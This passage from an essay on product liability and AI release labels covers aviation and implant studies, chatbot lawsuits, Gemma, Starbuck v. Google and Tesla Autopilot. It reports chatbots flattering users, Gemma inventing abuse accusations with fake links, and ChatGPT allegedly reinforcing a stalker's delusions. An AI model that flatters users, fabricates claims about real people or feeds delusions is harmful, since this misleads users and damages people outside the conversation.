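Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to test whether people take less care when someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. They sampled 20,000 aircraft, half of which had been in an accident, from a registry of more than 210,000, and weighted the sample to match the whole fleet. The sample covered 367,176 aircraft-years between 1982 and 2003. They compared planes above and below the age limit, before and after the Act, and controlled for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture.

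Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The estimate ranged from 10% to 19% depending on how ageing was modelled. A second test, limited to planes that turned 18 after the Act, gave nearly the same result. A check that falsely dated the Act to 1987 found no effect, as it should. The final paper put the drop at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution post by Tabarrok.

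Pilots and owners seem to have changed their habits. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by two-thirds from a low level. Helland and Tabarrok also looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, because the planes in them should be close to a random sample. In that group, more crews wore seatbelts and filed flight plans, and more planes had passed a recent inspection.

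The overall drop in accidents is better supported than its breakdown by severity. The 2008 paper estimated 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that deadly accidents fell at the same rate as others. But when it split accidents by severity, it found a decline only in minor ones, and the size of that decline, about 100%, is implausible. Tabarrok's account of the final version reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also declined.

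The study holds the manufacturers' care fixed, so it can't show whether liability would make them more or less careful with their next design. In AI, the nearest equivalent to an aircraft already sold is a file of weights that people have downloaded and the developer can no longer change. Even in that case, pilots are unusual users because they are trained, their own lives are at stake, and they knew about the change in the law because their associations had lobbied for it. Helland and Tabarrok warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that its customers have a lot of safety information. Brindle's subscriber can check the packet of paracetamol but can't inspect the model, and a stranger attacked with a model's help can't take any precautions.

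A second aviation study, *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), found that liability also led to deaths by changing which planes people flew. It estimates that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built planes, which crash more often.

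Liability was probably not the only cause of the collapse in sales, because shipments had recovered to only 2,137 by 2003, though manufacturers still faced claims over their newer planes. AI has no close parallel to the ageing fleet, because companies replace models within months, but it does have one to the home-built planes. If liability made hosted chatbots expensive or unhelpful enough, some users would switch to downloaded models with the safeguards removed.

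### Suppliers of implant materials

The implant study is more relevant to AI developers, because patients sued companies that had supplied a raw material to other firms. DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars from it. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

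DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying the makers of permanent implants. In a survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and most often cited fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Suppliers that kept selling often required the buyer to cover the supplier's legal costs and prove it had the insurance to do so.

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a small model. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit of material varies evenly between 0 and 1. If a supplier has no production costs or liability, it charges 0.5 and sells to half of the makers. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. With *l* at 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter of the makers buy. Once *l* is above 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the legal cost, so the supplier leaves.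 Leaving is easy if the supplier earns nearly all its money elsewhere, as these companies did.

The study sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into implant and non-implant categories by their wording. It left out jaw and breast implants, the products involved in the scandals. After 1990, patenting in the implant categories was 36% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other devices. Applications to sell new implants in the highest-risk regulatory class fell by about half, although that estimate is less certain. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont.

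American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which faced the same American patients and courts but could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. This points to the shortage of materials as the reason implant makers cut back, rather than frightened patients or the makers' own fear of being sued. Hospital data also show no significant fall in implant operations relative to other procedures.

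In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that take no part in designing, testing or making an implant, if the material they supply is not defective. Implant patenting had caught up again four or five years later. The evidence that the Act caused this recovery is much weaker, because the difference between the periods before and after it is only marginally significant, and implant makers had meanwhile found other suppliers and offered them better guarantees.

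Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on a supplier's technology are small enough to go bankrupt. A developer that sells one model to thousands of firms could respond to liability by refusing to supply the riskiest ones, such as makers of medical or mental-health apps, instead of making the model safer for those uses. Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain leaves out this possibility because in it the provider recovers its liability through higher fees. The material suppliers mostly didn't try to do that, probably because negotiating separate contracts with many small buyers would have cost more than the business was worth.

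The AI case also differs greatly from DuPont's. DuPont's polymer was a general-purpose material, and DuPont had no special knowledge of jaw implants. A model produces the answers that users read, and its developer can test those answers and retrain the model. A developer that hosts the model can also monitor how apps use it. A law like the 1998 Act could therefore excuse the company best placed to prevent the harm, unless courts found the model itself defective. Supplying other firms is also a large part of some AI developers' business, so they would find it harder to stop than DuPont did.

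Patents do not measure safety either. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not fully account for the injuries some of them would have caused.

Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (published in a journal in 2026), examines lawsuits over finished devices. They found that after such lawsuits, companies introduced fewer new products in the same device category, even if they had not been sued themselves. The companies kept launching products in other categories, and their patenting did not slow down. If AI developers behave similarly, lawsuits over companion chatbots would delay new companion chatbots across the industry but would not affect coding tools.

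### Research spending across industries

Liability can also lead companies to do more research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using each company's spending on liability insurance to measure its expected liability. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to the size of the business) by 15%. At very high levels, it lowered research intensity. Liability was more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid claims over design defects.

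This comparison is between companies in one period, not before and after a sudden change in the law, so other differences between the companies could explain the result. Drug makers, for example, sell risky products and also do a lot of research, and they would do so under almost any liability rule. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but rarely remove it. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo does offer some support, though. It found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice, presumably because doctors had less reason to want devices that reduced their risk of being sued.

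The studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Moderate liability gave manufacturers a reason to improve their products, while the material suppliers faced legal costs far out of proportion to their sales and had little control over the implants. Nobody has worked out where AI developers fall between these two cases. Their research budgets would be a poor guide to whether liability improves safety, because most of the money goes into making models more capable, and a 15% increase could make the models more dangerous.

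### What Character.AI and OpenAI did after families sued

For AI itself, the evidence consists mainly of changes that two companies announced around the time of lawsuits.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies on the 22nd | On the same day it announces changes to its models for under-18s, a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters are not real |
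| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies on the 9th | On the 12th it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| August and September 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI on 26 August | On the same day OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It launches parental controls on 29 September |
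| September and October 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, including both of these, about children's safety. California passes a law on companion chatbots, and two senators propose banning them for minors | On 29 October Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

The timing is weaker evidence that lawsuits work than it appears. A new safeguard takes more than a few hours to design and test, so the companies must have begun some of this work before the complaints arrived. They may have expected the suits or been planning the changes anyway.

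OpenAI had also made similar changes before the Raine family sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, after users complained, and on 4 August it introduced reminders to take a break. Reputation and competition seem to have prompted those changes, but Garcia had already sued Character Technologies, and by August a judge had let most of her case proceed. OpenAI's lawyers could see that it might be sued too. Galasso and Luo's result on device makers that nobody had sued suggests that lawsuits against one company do influence others, so OpenAI before August 2025 is not a clear example of a company free from legal pressure.

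Comparing a company's safety practices before and after a lawsuit can't show the lawsuit's effect on its own, because a single death can lead to a lawsuit, newspaper coverage, a letter from a regulator and a rival's advertisement about its own parental controls within a few weeks. Character.AI, for example, cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the end of open-ended chats for minors. To isolate the lawsuit's effect, a researcher would need a similar company that had the same bad publicity and regulatory attention but no prospect of being sued.

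The announcements are also weak evidence of how much care the companies take. A pop-up notice costs almost nothing. Ending open-ended chats for minors is a serious sacrifice, but it lowers the activity level, and the chatbot may be no safer for the adults who still use it. Both companies were by then selling ordinary consumer subscriptions, so these episodes can't show whether they would have responded differently under a research label.

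### Insurers and Anthropic's filing

Insurers have started to avoid AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities. Some specialist insurers, however, sell cover for AI failures.

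These exclusions depend on the technology involved, so a firm would gain nothing under them by choosing a model labelled "stable" over an experimental one. Losing cover could make a solvent company more careful, because it would have to pay for accidents itself, or less careful, because it could no longer earn lower premiums by preventing them. For a two-person start-up that couldn't pay a large judgment anyway, losing insurance may only mean that the victim gets nothing. The implant suppliers that stayed in the market did so partly because their buyers could show proof of insurance. A model developer might not be able to get the same reassurance from its customers.

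Anthropic described its own safety risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before such a sale, with the American securities regulator. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks to investors. In those pages, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to put adequate safety measures in place if its models develop too quickly, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

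Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This is an example of the judgment-proof problem. Anthropic also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Liability is supposed to counter that worry by making it expensive for rivals to skip the tests.

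These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic does. Companies list every risk they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out, and a long list does them little harm. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct, so its safety spending may respond to liability differently from an ordinary company's. None of these warnings shows how much Anthropic would cut from its safety budget if the risk of lawsuits disappeared.

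### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how liability or release labels affect what AI developers spend on safety.

Liability's effect on AI developers' investment in safety is hard to measure because developers seldom publish comparable safety budgets and the law rarely changes for one developer but not its competitors. Some countries wrote the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law sooner than others, but comparing them would not isolate the effect. A developer normally offers the same model in Budapest and Vienna, so its care would be the same in both even if its liability differed. The directive's cut-off date for older products resembles the 18-year limit for aircraft, but it is harder to use as a test because a substantial update can bring an old chatbot under the new rules, whereas an aircraft maker could not update a plane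 it had sold in 1976.

Researchers studying labels could count the tests that a developer reports for its previews and for its full releases, and they would probably find fewer for the previews. It would be hard to tell whether the developer ran fewer tests because it expected less liability, or chose the word "preview" because it had not finished testing.

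## What research, experimental and developer-only labels change

American law is fairly clear that a release label doesn't by itself free a maker from responsibility for uses it didn't intend but could foresee. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if the maker printed "for sitting only" on it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from a case about a Tesla, includes this principle in the consumer-expectations test, which covers both intended uses and other uses the maker could reasonably have predicted. The manufacturer isn't liable for every foreseeable accident, because the product must also be unreasonably dangerous.

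A label matters to the extent that it changes who uses a model and what they reasonably expect from it. Brindle could hardly foresee a woman with flu asking its chatbot about paracetamol if the word "experimental" kept away everyone except toxicologists. But if anyone can open the page, Brindle can easily foresee that question, and its chat logs may already contain it from hundreds of people like her.

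The number of users also affects how much care is worth paying for. In the earlier example, a release did $100 million of expected harm if the developer spent nothing on care, and the efficient amount to spend was $23.0 million. Suppose a preview reaches only a fifth as many people, and the harm falls in proportion. Efficient spending drops to $6.9 million, so an accurate label can justify spending less. But if the developer spends $6.9 million and the whole public uses the model, expected harm is $50 million instead of $10 million. Harm from deliberate misuse also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users, because one person with a dangerous plan can do enormous damage even in a small preview.

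What people expect of a model depends on everything the company tells them, including its advertising. A user who reads that a model is both experimental and the best in the world has no obvious reason to believe the first claim over the second.

### Two early research releases

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to collect feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Almost anyone could sign up, and a million people did within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI began selling a $20 subscription in February 2023, but the chat page still had the words "free research preview" at the bottom for months afterwards.

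OpenAI did learn a great deal from those users, so the label accurately described one purpose of the release, but it didn't show who would use ChatGPT. After the first week, OpenAI could not have claimed that it didn't foresee ordinary people using ChatGPT for homework, medical questions or companionship.

Meta tried harder to keep its release within research. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model under a licence that banned commercial use, and it reviewed researchers' applications for access case by case. About a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download, and by mid-March hobbyists were running the model on laptops. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

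Meta's label described its model's audience much more accurately than OpenAI's did, but only for a week. Then the model's files leaked, and Meta could not get them back. The leak was foreseeable. If a developer sends a file to 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Paying subscribers got it first, and free users of the Gemini app got it within days. Google did not publish a model card.

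Google had made three relevant promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out:

- At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish safety reports for major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art.
- In October 2023 it accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and can't do.
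- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised transparency about its risk assessments and about the role of outside testers.

A Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published the card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after launch, and a longer report in late June.

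If Google's account is right, the label delayed publishing the test results but not the testing, which is a much smaller failing than releasing an untested model. But nobody outside Google could check that account during the three weeks when the public was using the model for free. The label didn't limit who could use the model, and Google was advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would raise an ordinary user's expectations. The "experimental" label would probably have given Google little protection in a lawsuit over an injury from those weeks.

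On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they complained about the delay, the lack of detail in the first card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government testers had taken part. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers along with the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered Fortune's questions about the institute's involvement.

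Some AI safety commentators thought Google hadn't clearly broken any commitment. The Seoul pledge set no deadline and did not require a card for every release. It also let companies withhold information that was commercially sensitive or would increase risk. The lawmakers' letter lends this view some support, because they asked Google to define deployment, which they would not have needed to do if the pledge had defined it.

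This defence is weaker for the White House pledge, which covered public releases of models beyond the state of the art, because Google had released the model publicly and advertised it as the leader. But that pledge had no deadline either, and without one a company can nearly always say its report is on the way. Google seems to have broken the spirit of its promises, though perhaps not their wording. California's SB 53 has since closed this gap for the largest developers by requiring a report at deployment, subject to its exception for evaluation.

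The label may not have caused the delay. In the same period, OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. It then declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". A developer that wants to delay publishing can cite a model's maturity, its capability or some other reason.

### Gemma and the developer label

Gemma is Google's family of small models with downloadable weights. Until the end of October 2025, people could also use it in AI Studio, a Google website for software developers. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative about Gemma's false claims linking her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations. She then found that when asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma responded with a made-up accusation and links to news articles that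 did not exist.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within days. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions and had never intended the model as a consumer tool. Developers could still use Gemma through an API or download it.

Google's explanation is about intended use, but the legal question is about foreseeable use. AI Studio had a chat box, and people didn't have to be developers to open an account, so Google could have expected some of them to ask about politicians.

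*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes her second letter to Google, dated 21 November. By her account, Google had replied that fabrications like Gemma's were unavoidable in all large language models and had distinguished "consumer products" from "developer models". She answered that Gemini did not make up an accusation when asked the same question, so Google knew how to prevent the harm and had released Gemma without the safeguards. She also objected that removing Gemma from one website did not affect the hundreds of applications developers had already built it into. She said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure almost certainly counts downloads, not people.

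Blackburn's comparison with Gemini rests on one question and proves less than she suggests. Gemma is far smaller than Gemini. The largest model in the Gemma 3 series has 27 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single powerful chip, and small models store fewer facts and tend to invent more. The Gemini app can also search the web before it answers. Blackburn reported Gemini's answer three weeks after the scandal, when Google could already have fixed it.

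But the size of the model is not a complete excuse. A small model may lack the facts to answer whether anyone has accused a senator of a crime, but its developer can train it to decline such questions without making it bigger. Google could also have added a filter to the copy of Gemma it hosted in AI Studio.

Developers who build on a model often want to see how it behaves without filters so that they can decide what to add. This justifies fewer safeguards if the users really are developers, but it is a poor justification for a website that anyone can use.

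A proper test would put several hundred questions about named people to Gemma and to a small Gemini model of similar ability, with web search turned off for both. If both invented accusations equally often, size would explain most of the difference Blackburn found. The researchers could then add Gemini's filters to Gemma. If the accusations stopped, Google could have prevented them with little effort and had chosen not to. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Both explanations are probably partly right, in that Gemma was too small to contain the answer and Google let it make one up because it thought of the users as developers.

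Google's decision to withdraw the model would make little difference in court. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later fix as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage companies from fixing problems.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck's complaints about Google's chatbots went back to 2023. He sued the company in Delaware on 22 October 2025 for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson said that day that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, its first chatbot, which Google had "addressed in 2023". This seems inconsistent with the complaint, which seeks damages for 22 statements, all made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record.

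Whether a chatbot is a product doesn't matter in Starbuck's case against Google, because it is a defamation case. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that the people responsible at Google acted with "actual malice", meaning they knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, Delaware only required Starbuck to show that success was possible, not that it was likely, and she gave him the benefit of the doubt on three main points.

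- **Readers.** The chatbot told Starbuck that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the chatbot unreliable and then rely on its figures. Adams replied that it might have told the truth about this.
- **Warnings to Google.** Starbuck wrote to the company's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements.
- **Motive.** The chatbot also told him that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked.

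Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the last of these, which Adams called "sensational". The chatbot's answer is poor evidence, because a chatbot can make up a story about its own design as easily as one about Starbuck, and he may have led it to the answer. The letters could be much stronger evidence, depending on what they contained and who at Google read them.

Adams grouped Bard, Gemini and Gemma together as "Google AI", so Gemma's developer label made no difference to her ruling. Google relied on its accuracy warnings rather than that label, so she had no label argument to reject, and she left the effect of the warnings for later. The label could still matter at trial. If only engineers testing a model saw a false statement, few of them would have believed it, and Starbuck's reputation would have suffered less. His complaint also covers Gemini, which casts some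 doubt on Blackburn's suggestion that Google had already solved the problem in its consumer model.

Google released Bard for "early access" in March 2023, and in the same case it argued that Starbuck's complaints about Bard were irrelevant to newer models. Adams would not disregard them, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a flaw. Complaints about an early version may therefore help to show what a company knew about the finished one.

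Claims Journal (2026) fairly described Adams as having "punted" on the new legal questions. The case has moved to discovery, when the two sides must hand over evidence, and there appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

### Diagnostic tests for "research use only"

Makers of medical tests have used a research label for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates diagnostic tests as medical devices. It exempts a test still in the laboratory research phase from most of the requirements for devices if the packaging carries the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

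The label can save a company a lot of money, and hospital laboratories have bought research tests and used them on patients. The FDA responded with guidance in November 2013. Under the guidance, the FDA considers everything about how a company distributes a test, not just the wording on the box. Advertisements that make claims about diagnosing patients, instructions for interpreting a patient's result, and technical help for a hospital preparing the test for clinical use are all evidence that the company intends the test for diagnosis. The FDA can then treat the test as an illegally marketed device.

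Under that approach, Google's consumer app and benchmark claims would have counted against calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. A developer that calls its chatbot a research tool while its sales staff help a clinic set it up for patients would be in an even worse position.

A 2011 draft of the FDA's guidance expected companies to stop selling research tests to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis, but the FDA dropped that part from the final version. A company that follows the guidance could still lose a negligence case to a patient, because a seller's knowledge of how customers really use its product is close to the best evidence of foreseeable use.

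The comparison is limited because most buyers of these tests are laboratories with trained staff who know what "research use only" means. Chatbot users have no such training, and "experimental" has no official definition for them to learn.

### Tesla's "beta" Autopilot

For years, Tesla described part of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, as "beta" software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing next to the SUV.

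The owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver. But the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury should decide whether this was a design defect. There was plenty of evidence that Tesla could have enforced its own restriction:

- The car could tell from its GPS what class of road it was on.
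- Tesla already blocked Autopilot when the driver's seatbelt was unfastened or a door was open.
- The plaintiffs' experts testified that other carmakers confined similar systems to suitable roads.
- After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had recommended that Tesla and other makers do the same.

Tesla also had records of how McGee drove. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

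Autopilot's beta label didn't protect Tesla, and the plaintiffs tried to use it against the company. One of their experts, Alan Moore, wanted to testify that putting beta software into mass-produced cars was itself a defect. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida excluded that opinion because he had not explained what "beta" meant for a car or why it made the car more dangerous. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla hadn't adequately warned drivers that Autopilot was still in beta.

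A developer that wants to rely on the label "experimental" could run into Moore's problem, because a court won't learn anything from the word alone. The developer would have to show what the label meant in practice, for example that two named tests were unfinished and that users knew it.

Tesla's other wording made the system sound more capable. Federal safety regulators found the name "Autopilot" misleading. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for the car, but testified that he had thought of the system as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

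In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The verdict gave the victims' side $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

These victims were bystanders, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If McGee had been injured and the blame divided the same way, he would have recovered nothing under the rules in most states. The effect of a release label may also depend on who is harmed. The label could reduce what Brindle's subscriber recovers, because she could have read it, but it is no defense against a claim by a stranger who never saw it.

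Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 9 July with three other business groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that McGee overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that ordinary buyers did not expect a car to restrict where they could use Autopilot. The groups warn that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

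The worry about incentives is reasonable, since a carmaker that offered no driver assistance would not have faced this claim. But it doesn't fit this case well, because Tesla had already decided which roads Autosteer was meant for and said so in the manual, and the plaintiffs wanted the car to enforce that limit. The appeal court may still disagree with the jury, particularly over the punitive damages. In February 2025, a Florida state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, although Bloom thought the evidence in her case was stronger.

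AI developers can't copy the road restriction exactly, because they have no equivalent of GPS for checking whether a user is a scientist or a patient. But a developer that hosts its model can often recognise a question about doses, and it can see from its logs what people use the model for. If those logs show thousands of patients using a research preview, they will be as awkward for the developer as McGee's strikeouts were for Tesla.

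### What would make a research label accurate

For a research label to count, the developer needs to change who can use the model, what they can do with it and how the model is advertised. Most of these changes have a low-effort version that leaves the model's actual use much the same.

| Limit | Cheap version | Version that fits the label |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A box to tick that reads "I am a researcher" | The developer checks applications, caps the number of users and gives each a named account |
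| What they can do | Terms that forbid medical use | The hosted model declines questions about patients, and staff review the logs and close accounts |
| Marketing | "Experimental" in small type under a claim to lead the benchmarks | No consumer advertising, and known failures appear next to the scores |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | A published end date, after which the developer either completes the full tests or closes the preview |
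| Purpose | "To learn from our users" | A stated research question and a promise to publish what the developer finds |

Access matters most because it directly changes who could be hurt by using the model. If Brindle admits only 50 pharmacologists, the relevant expectations are a pharmacologist's, and a pharmacologist is likely to check a dose of eight grams before anyone swallows it. Limits on use come next, though they depend on software that makes mistakes. Marketing limits won't keep a determined patient out, but they stop the company from creating expectations that contradict the label. Terms of use are the weakest because people rarely read them.

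Under these limits, fifty pharmacologists will miss faults that a million users would find in a day, and Brindle would give up the publicity and the subscribers. A company that won't accept those losses probably wants a product launch.

Even careful limits on access don't protect people outside the preview. The research preview of GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI limited to vetted organisations, was much closer to the right-hand column than ChatGPT's was in 2022. But those organisations included drug companies. If one of them relied on a wrong answer while designing a medicine, it could harm a patient who had never heard of the model.

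## What disclaimers, warnings and terms of use can do

Release labels usually come with small print. Developers often put disclaimers, warnings and restrictions on use in the same paragraph, but each has a different legal effect. Brindle might use all three.

| Brindle's wording | What it does | Whom it affects | Where it matters in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclaimer:** "We are not liable for injuries" | Tries to limit what Brindle owes | People who accepted the terms | Mostly contract claims and business losses |
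| **Warning:** "Brindle can make mistakes, so check important answers" | Gives users information | Binds nobody, but may help anyone who reads it | Claims over design, warnings, carelessness or defamation |
| **Use restriction:** "Do not use Brindle for medical advice" | Forbids a use | People who accepted the terms | Arguments that the user misused the chatbot and shares the blame |

### Disclaimers and injuries

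Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a disclaimer or waiver does not bar or reduce a valid products liability claim when a new product injures someone. The drafters' reason, quoted in Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998), is that most users are presumed to lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves. The drafters left open whether well-informed consumers, perhaps acting through a powerful consumer group, could give up the right to sue in exchange for a benefit such as guaranteed compensation, but a person who clicks "I agree" to open a chatbot hasn't negotiated such an exchange.

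Sellers have more freedom to limit liability for financial losses than for personal injury. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller offer goods "as is" and limit the buyer's remedy to a repair or refund. But section 2-719 of the Code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, and makes no such presumption for commercial losses. Sophia's *Problems with Strict Products Liability*, an online law lesson, explains that the Code's warranty rules don't govern strict liability in tort.

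Suppose a pharmacy pays Brindle $1,000 a month for its help desk, under terms that cap Brindle's liability at a year's fees. If an outage costs the pharmacy $300,000 in sales, it will probably recover no more than $12,000. Courts disagree about how far the Code covers hosted software, but ordinary contract law also lets businesses agree to such caps. If the help desk recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, the cap doesn't limit what she can claim from Brindle, because she never agreed to it.

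Section 18 helps only people who have a products liability claim. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, a waiver has a better chance of defeating the negligence claim that remains. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a California appeals court enforced a ski shop's rental waiver against a customer's negligence claim but not against strict products liability. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court rejected a negligence waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign, partly because patients need treatment and can't negotiate. A chatbot that people use for medical questions falls somewhere between the ski shop and the hospital. Whether a chatbot is a product could therefore matter more for waivers than for the standard of care.

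### People who never agreed

Terms of use don't bind people who haven't agreed to them. A woman suing as Doe claims that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff in one of the Florida State University cases is the widow of a man killed in the shooting. OpenAI's contract with the stalker or the gunman can't limit what it owes these women.

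In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's highest court reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a car before choosing it. Minnesota's standard jury instruction on design, which Steenson quotes, also extends the manufacturer's duty to anyone likely to be exposed to harm by a foreseeable use of the product.

The user's conduct can still reduce what a bystander collects from the company. A jury may decide that the user ignored a clear warning and deserves most of the blame. In many states, the company then pays only its own share of at least some of the damages, and the bystander has to recover the rest from a user who may have no money.

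### Warnings and safer designs

The Second Restatement let a seller assume that people would read and follow its warnings, so a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. The Third Restatement is stricter and requires a company to design a danger out of its product if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place.

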